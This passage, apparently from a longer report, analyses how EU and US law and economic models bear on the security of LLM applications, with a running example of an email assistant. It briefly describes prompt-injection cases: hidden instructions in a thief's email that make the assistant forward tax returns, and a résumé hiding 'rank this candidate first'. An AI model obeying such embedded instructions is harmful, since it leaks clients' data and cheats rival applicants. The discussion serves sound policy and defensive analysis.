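Moore cited legal research showing that rules and liability work best together, but doubted that either would work well in cybersecurity. Firms hide incidents, so regulators don't know how much harm occurs, and courts often fail to make firms pay for all of it. Moore therefore put more hope in disclosure, and called compliance-based security "at best a qualified failure".

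### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets safety rules and disclosure duties for hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of any severe security incident and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

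| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether the manufacturer suspects an attack |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | General description and any protective measures | Initial assessment and any protective measures |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or partial remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

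The manufacturer must also inform affected users. According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duty includes products that were already on the market.

The design requirements begin on December 11, 2027. Depending on its risks, a product will need secure default settings, access controls, activity logs and a way to install security updates. The manufacturer will have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be in use for less time. Shipping early and patching later becomes less attractive because a builder has to include years of repairs in the cost of launching.

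A company that breaks the main design or reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Small firms don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the later deadlines still apply to them.

The effect of such fines on a builder's behavior depends on how often authorities catch violations. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the builder that bears 30% of the losses saves about $45,800 by choosing the security spending that minimizes its own costs rather than everyone's. If authorities catch 1% of such builders, the fine has to exceed about $4.6 million to outweigh that saving. The law allows a fine that large, but a ten-person firm couldn't pay it. If the firm owns only $200,000, authorities would have to catch it about 23% of the time for a fine to outweigh the saving. Authorities can also order a firm to withdraw a dangerous product,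 which may worry a small builder more than a fine beyond its means.

### Does the act cover the email assistant?

Whether the act would change what builders do depends on where their software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it covers an app that a user downloads and installs, but generally not one that the user reaches only through a web browser. The European Commission published guidance on this distinction in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities are likely to follow it.

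| Version of the email assistant | Does the act cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| App installed on a phone or computer | Yes, together with the builder's own online software that the app needs |
| Browser extension | Yes |
| Service used only through a web browser | Generally no |

The browser version may have access to the same mailboxes, use the same model and endanger the same clients. Another EU law, NIS2, sets security duties for providers of online services, but it generally applies only to medium-sized and larger firms. The ten-person builder of a browser-only assistant would therefore fall outside both laws, though the GDPR would still require it to protect personal data.

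Because of this gap, a builder that wants to avoid the Cyber Resilience Act could drop its installed app and offer the assistant only in a browser, without making anyone safer. The EU's new product liability rules don't create this incentive, because they cover software however the maker supplies it.

An installed assistant usually sends text to a language model on the model provider's computers. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), treats ready-made online services from other companies much like components. The manufacturer must assess the risks they create, check the supplier, and build protections into its own product. A rented language model seems to fit this description. If so, the builder would be responsible for limiting what a hijacked model can do, and the model provider would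 have no duties under the act for that service.

### Is a successful prompt injection an exploited vulnerability?

The act doesn't mention prompt injection, but its definitions are broad. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Neither definition requires a programming error or an available fix.

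Suppose hidden instructions in a thief's email get the installed assistant to forward the accountancy practice's tax returns. The builder would probably have to report the model's susceptibility to those instructions, because the thief exploited it without permission. The builder couldn't avoid this duty by blaming the model provider. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in someone else's component if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

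Even if the authorities accepted that a model's susceptibility to manipulation is not a vulnerability, the theft would probably count as a severe incident, because that category includes incidents that harm a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. But a demonstration by researchers on their own test accounts would not count as active exploitation, because no malicious actor was involved.

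The builder's duties after the first report are less clear. Attackers can reword a successful injection endlessly, and the builder could argue that every version exploits the same weakness. The final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, so the builder doesn't need a complete fix before filing it. Blocking messages to new addresses would probably count as a mitigating measure.

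The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Under the Commission's draft, this means reasonable certainty after a prompt initial assessment. A builder that keeps few logs will rarely be that certain, so a reporting duty alone can discourage it from looking for attacks. The requirement to record security-related activity should weaken the incentive not to look, but it doesn't begin until December 2027.

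### When no complete fix exists

From December 2027, a manufacturer generally may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A ban that also covered every theoretical weakness could rule out almost any assistant that reads email from strangers. The Commission's draft leaves the manufacturer to judge the remaining risk.

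Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the July guidance, explains that a manufacturer can't accept a risk merely because removing it would be expensive or inconvenient for its business. If the available defenses aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The builder might therefore have to remove automatic sending or restrict it to approved addresses.

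A rule that requires a certain level of security addresses the externality directly, because that level doesn't depend on how much of the loss the builder bears. But the required level may not minimize total cost. A regulator could decide that automatic sending left too much risk even if the feature was worth more to the practice than all the losses it caused. The practice's clients might prefer the regulator's decision, since they bear much of the risk and get little of the benefit.

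### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The requirement applies to a tool that sorts job applications, even if customers use it only through a browser, but not to an ordinary email assistant.

A high-risk system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. An applicant who hides "rank this candidate first" in a résumé is attempting this kind of manipulation. Most of the harm would fall on rival applicants, who would probably never learn of it and have no contract with the builder.

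These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law adopted in 2026, the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The law delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A builder of a hiring tool therefore has sixteen more months before it or its rivals must comply.

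When both acts apply to a product, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements generally satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two acts apply together.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law that sets security standards for commercial software, including LLM applications. The Federal Trade Commission usually uses its power over unfair practices after something has gone wrong.

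Rules for particular industries can still affect a builder through its customers. The commission's Safeguards Rule, for example, treats tax preparers as financial institutions. If the accountancy practice is American and prepares individuals' tax returns, it must protect those clients' information, choose suppliers that can protect it too, require them by contract to do so, and check on them periodically. The practice then has a legal reason to ask the builder about access controls, but it may not know how to judge the answers.

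Every state has a law on notifying people about data breaches, and some, including Massachusetts and New York, also require reasonable security for personal data. When a supplier such as the builder has a breach, it typically has to tell the business that owns the data, which then tells the people affected. These laws cover only certain kinds of information, so a stolen tax return with a Social Security number would normally qualify, but a client's confidential email about a divorce might not.

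The newest state AI laws mostly do not cover application builders. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. Neither applies to a small firm merely because it builds a product on one of those models.

### What breach notification achieved

California passed the first American breach notification law in 2002, and other states followed at different times. In a 2011 study, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used these differences in timing to compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission before and after each state's law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

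Firms may have prevented more breaches, or people who received a notice may have protected themselves sooner. We can't tell these explanations apart from the number of thefts alone. Even if better security explained the whole effect, the effect would be small compared with the underinvestment in the Gordon–Loeb example. In that example, the chance of a breach would fall by 6% if the builder's share of the loss rose from 30% to 34%, and by 45% if the builder bore the whole loss.

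Moore describes other evidence that notification affects firms. One study found that companies' share prices fell after they reported a breach, and another found that firms invested more in measures such as encrypting hard drives. Many of the laws exempt encrypted data, so a firm that encrypts its data may not have to report a theft. Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but the email assistant has to read mail in decrypted form, and a hijacked assistant can forward whatever it can read.

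A notice about the email assistant would help the practice most, because the practice could cancel its subscription. The practice's clients could watch their accounts, but they could influence the builder only by complaining to the practice or leaving it. As Moore points out, giving people better information doesn't necessarily correct an externality.

### Labels and public incident reports

A security label informs buyers before they choose a product, unlike a breach notice, which arrives after the damage. Singapore has had a four-level label for connected devices since 2020. Its lowest level covers basics such as security updates and not shipping every device with the same password, and higher levels involve more demanding tests.

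An equivalent label for LLM applications would be most useful if it stated what the product can do, such as which data it can read and whether it can send mail without approval or contact unapproved addresses. An inspector can check such facts, and a small practice can understand them.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires that buyers be able to see, at the time of purchase, the date when security support ends, which is useful to them. The act also uses the CE mark, a general sign that a product meets EU requirements, but this may help buyers less. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. A careless builder might wrongly conclude that its assistant meets the requirements and apply the same mark as a careful builder.

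Public incident reports could help builders as well as buyers. A small builder has too few customers to measure whether a guardrail prevents breaches, but 100 builders with 100 customers each could have enough between them. Besides the breach reports, researchers would need to know how many customers had no breach and which defenses each product used. They would also have to account for the possibility that careful builders are more likely to buy guardrails.

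The EU's new reports won't automatically provide such data. They go to authorities, and the Commission's draft says manufacturers may share details only with the users concerned. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw remains open, because a public description could help other attackers, but the case for it is weaker once the builder has fixed the flaw.

Moore compares breach reports with the Toxics Release Inventory, an American database in which anyone can look up the chemicals released by nearby factories. He cites research that found the inventory reduced pollution. A similar database for LLM applications could record what the attacker got the product to do, which permissions made it possible, and which defense failed, without the text of the attack.

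### Outdated rules, paperwork and small builders

Rules can last longer than the technology they were written for. MCP went through five versions in less than two years, so a law that had copied the first version's login rules would soon have been obsolete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

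One answer is to regulate a firm's procedures instead of its technology, for example by requiring a written security program without specifying a filter or a login standard. Moore notes that such rules stay current for longer and are easier to check, but they encourage box-ticking. The builder could write a policy on prompt injection, train its staff once a year, and still give the assistant access to every mailbox.

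The Cyber Resilience Act mostly states the results a product must achieve and leaves the details to technical standards. A product that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply, which helps a builder that can't afford much legal advice. But a draft schedule from July 2026 sets a deadline of October 30, 2027 for some of the general standards, only six weeks before the design requirements begin to apply.

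Compliance costs also take a larger share of small builders' revenue. Suppose compliance costs every builder $30,000 a year and each customer pays $4,000 a year. A builder with 100 customers would spend 7.5% of its revenue on compliance, while one with 10,000 customers would spend less than 0.1%. Some small builders might leave the market, which would reduce competition.

Exempting small builders completely would also be a problem, because a firm's headcount is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A firm of ten people can hold the credentials for thousands of mailboxes. The rules could instead be lighter for products with less access. A writing aid with no access to private data would need little paperwork, while an assistant that can send mail would need more.

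A rule requiring logins on servers that hold customer data would be cheap to follow and unlikely to become obsolete, but a detailed rule on filtering prompt injections could make every builder pay for a defense that soon stops working.

### Can a minimum standard make products less safe?

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies only to builders. They assume that a provider first makes an AI model safer, and a builder then does further safety work for its own product. Safer products earn more revenue, which the provider and builder share.

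Suppose the provider does *x* units of safety work and the builder does *y*, so the product's safety is *x* + *y*. Each firm earns 2 per unit of safety, and the work costs the provider *x*² and the builder *y*². The provider's profit is then 2(*x* + *y*) − *x*², and the builder's is 2(*x* + *y*) − *y*². These numbers are invented, but the formulas follow a simple version of the model with the revenue split fixed in advance.

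| Minimum standard | Provider's work | Builder's work | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 3 for the product | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the provider and 3 for the product | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Without a standard, the product's safety is 2. Setting a minimum of 1.6 reduces safety to 1.6, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The provider now knows that the builder must reach 1.6 even if the provider does nothing. By stopping its own work, the provider gives up 0.8 in revenue and saves 1 in costs. The builder still makes a small profit, so it does only the required work. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety in the same way.

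A stricter minimum of 3 for the product raises safety, but the provider does just enough to keep the builder in business and takes nearly all the gain. Adding a minimum for the provider makes both firms better off than with no rules, because each wanted the other to do more and the law now requires it.

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of rule. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for builders never reduces the provider's investment, and a standard for the provider never reduces total safety. Very strict rules can still cause harm by leading builders to abandon the technology or the provider to leave the market.

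Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the models' different assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on how to share revenue before either does any safety work, so the provider keeps its share even if it leaves the builder with expensive work. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has done its work. A builder with more work left will pay less, so a provider that neglects safety earns less.

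In the worked example, the minimum no longer backfires if only the timing changes. If the firms split the gain equally after the provider has finished its work, a minimum slightly below the existing level of safety changes nothing, and one slightly above it leads the provider to do more.

Small builders rarely negotiate with a model provider. They usually pay a published price for a model that already exists, which is closer to Tsoy's timing, although the price won't fall because one builder has extra work to do. Providers that neglect security could also lose customers to competitors, but both economic models have only one provider. Both also assume that the regulator can enforce its standard, which is doubtful when nobody can reliably measure resistance to prompt injection.

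The backfiring effect also occurs only if the builder can do the safety work that the provider skips, and for prompt injection it often can't. If the provider did less, the builder would have to restrict the assistant's permissions or stop selling it, and the provider could lose a customer. The provider would therefore gain less from neglecting safety than it does in Laufer and colleagues' model.

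Their warning is still relevant to the Cyber Resilience Act. When an installed assistant uses a rented model, the act puts the duty on the assistant's builder. Under the Commission's draft, the model's provider has none. The AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to protect them against threats such as theft, but that is different from training the models to ignore a stranger's instructions. A minimum standard for that training would be closer to the two-sided rule that helps both firms in the example, if regulators could find a test that providers couldn't pass just by preparing for it.
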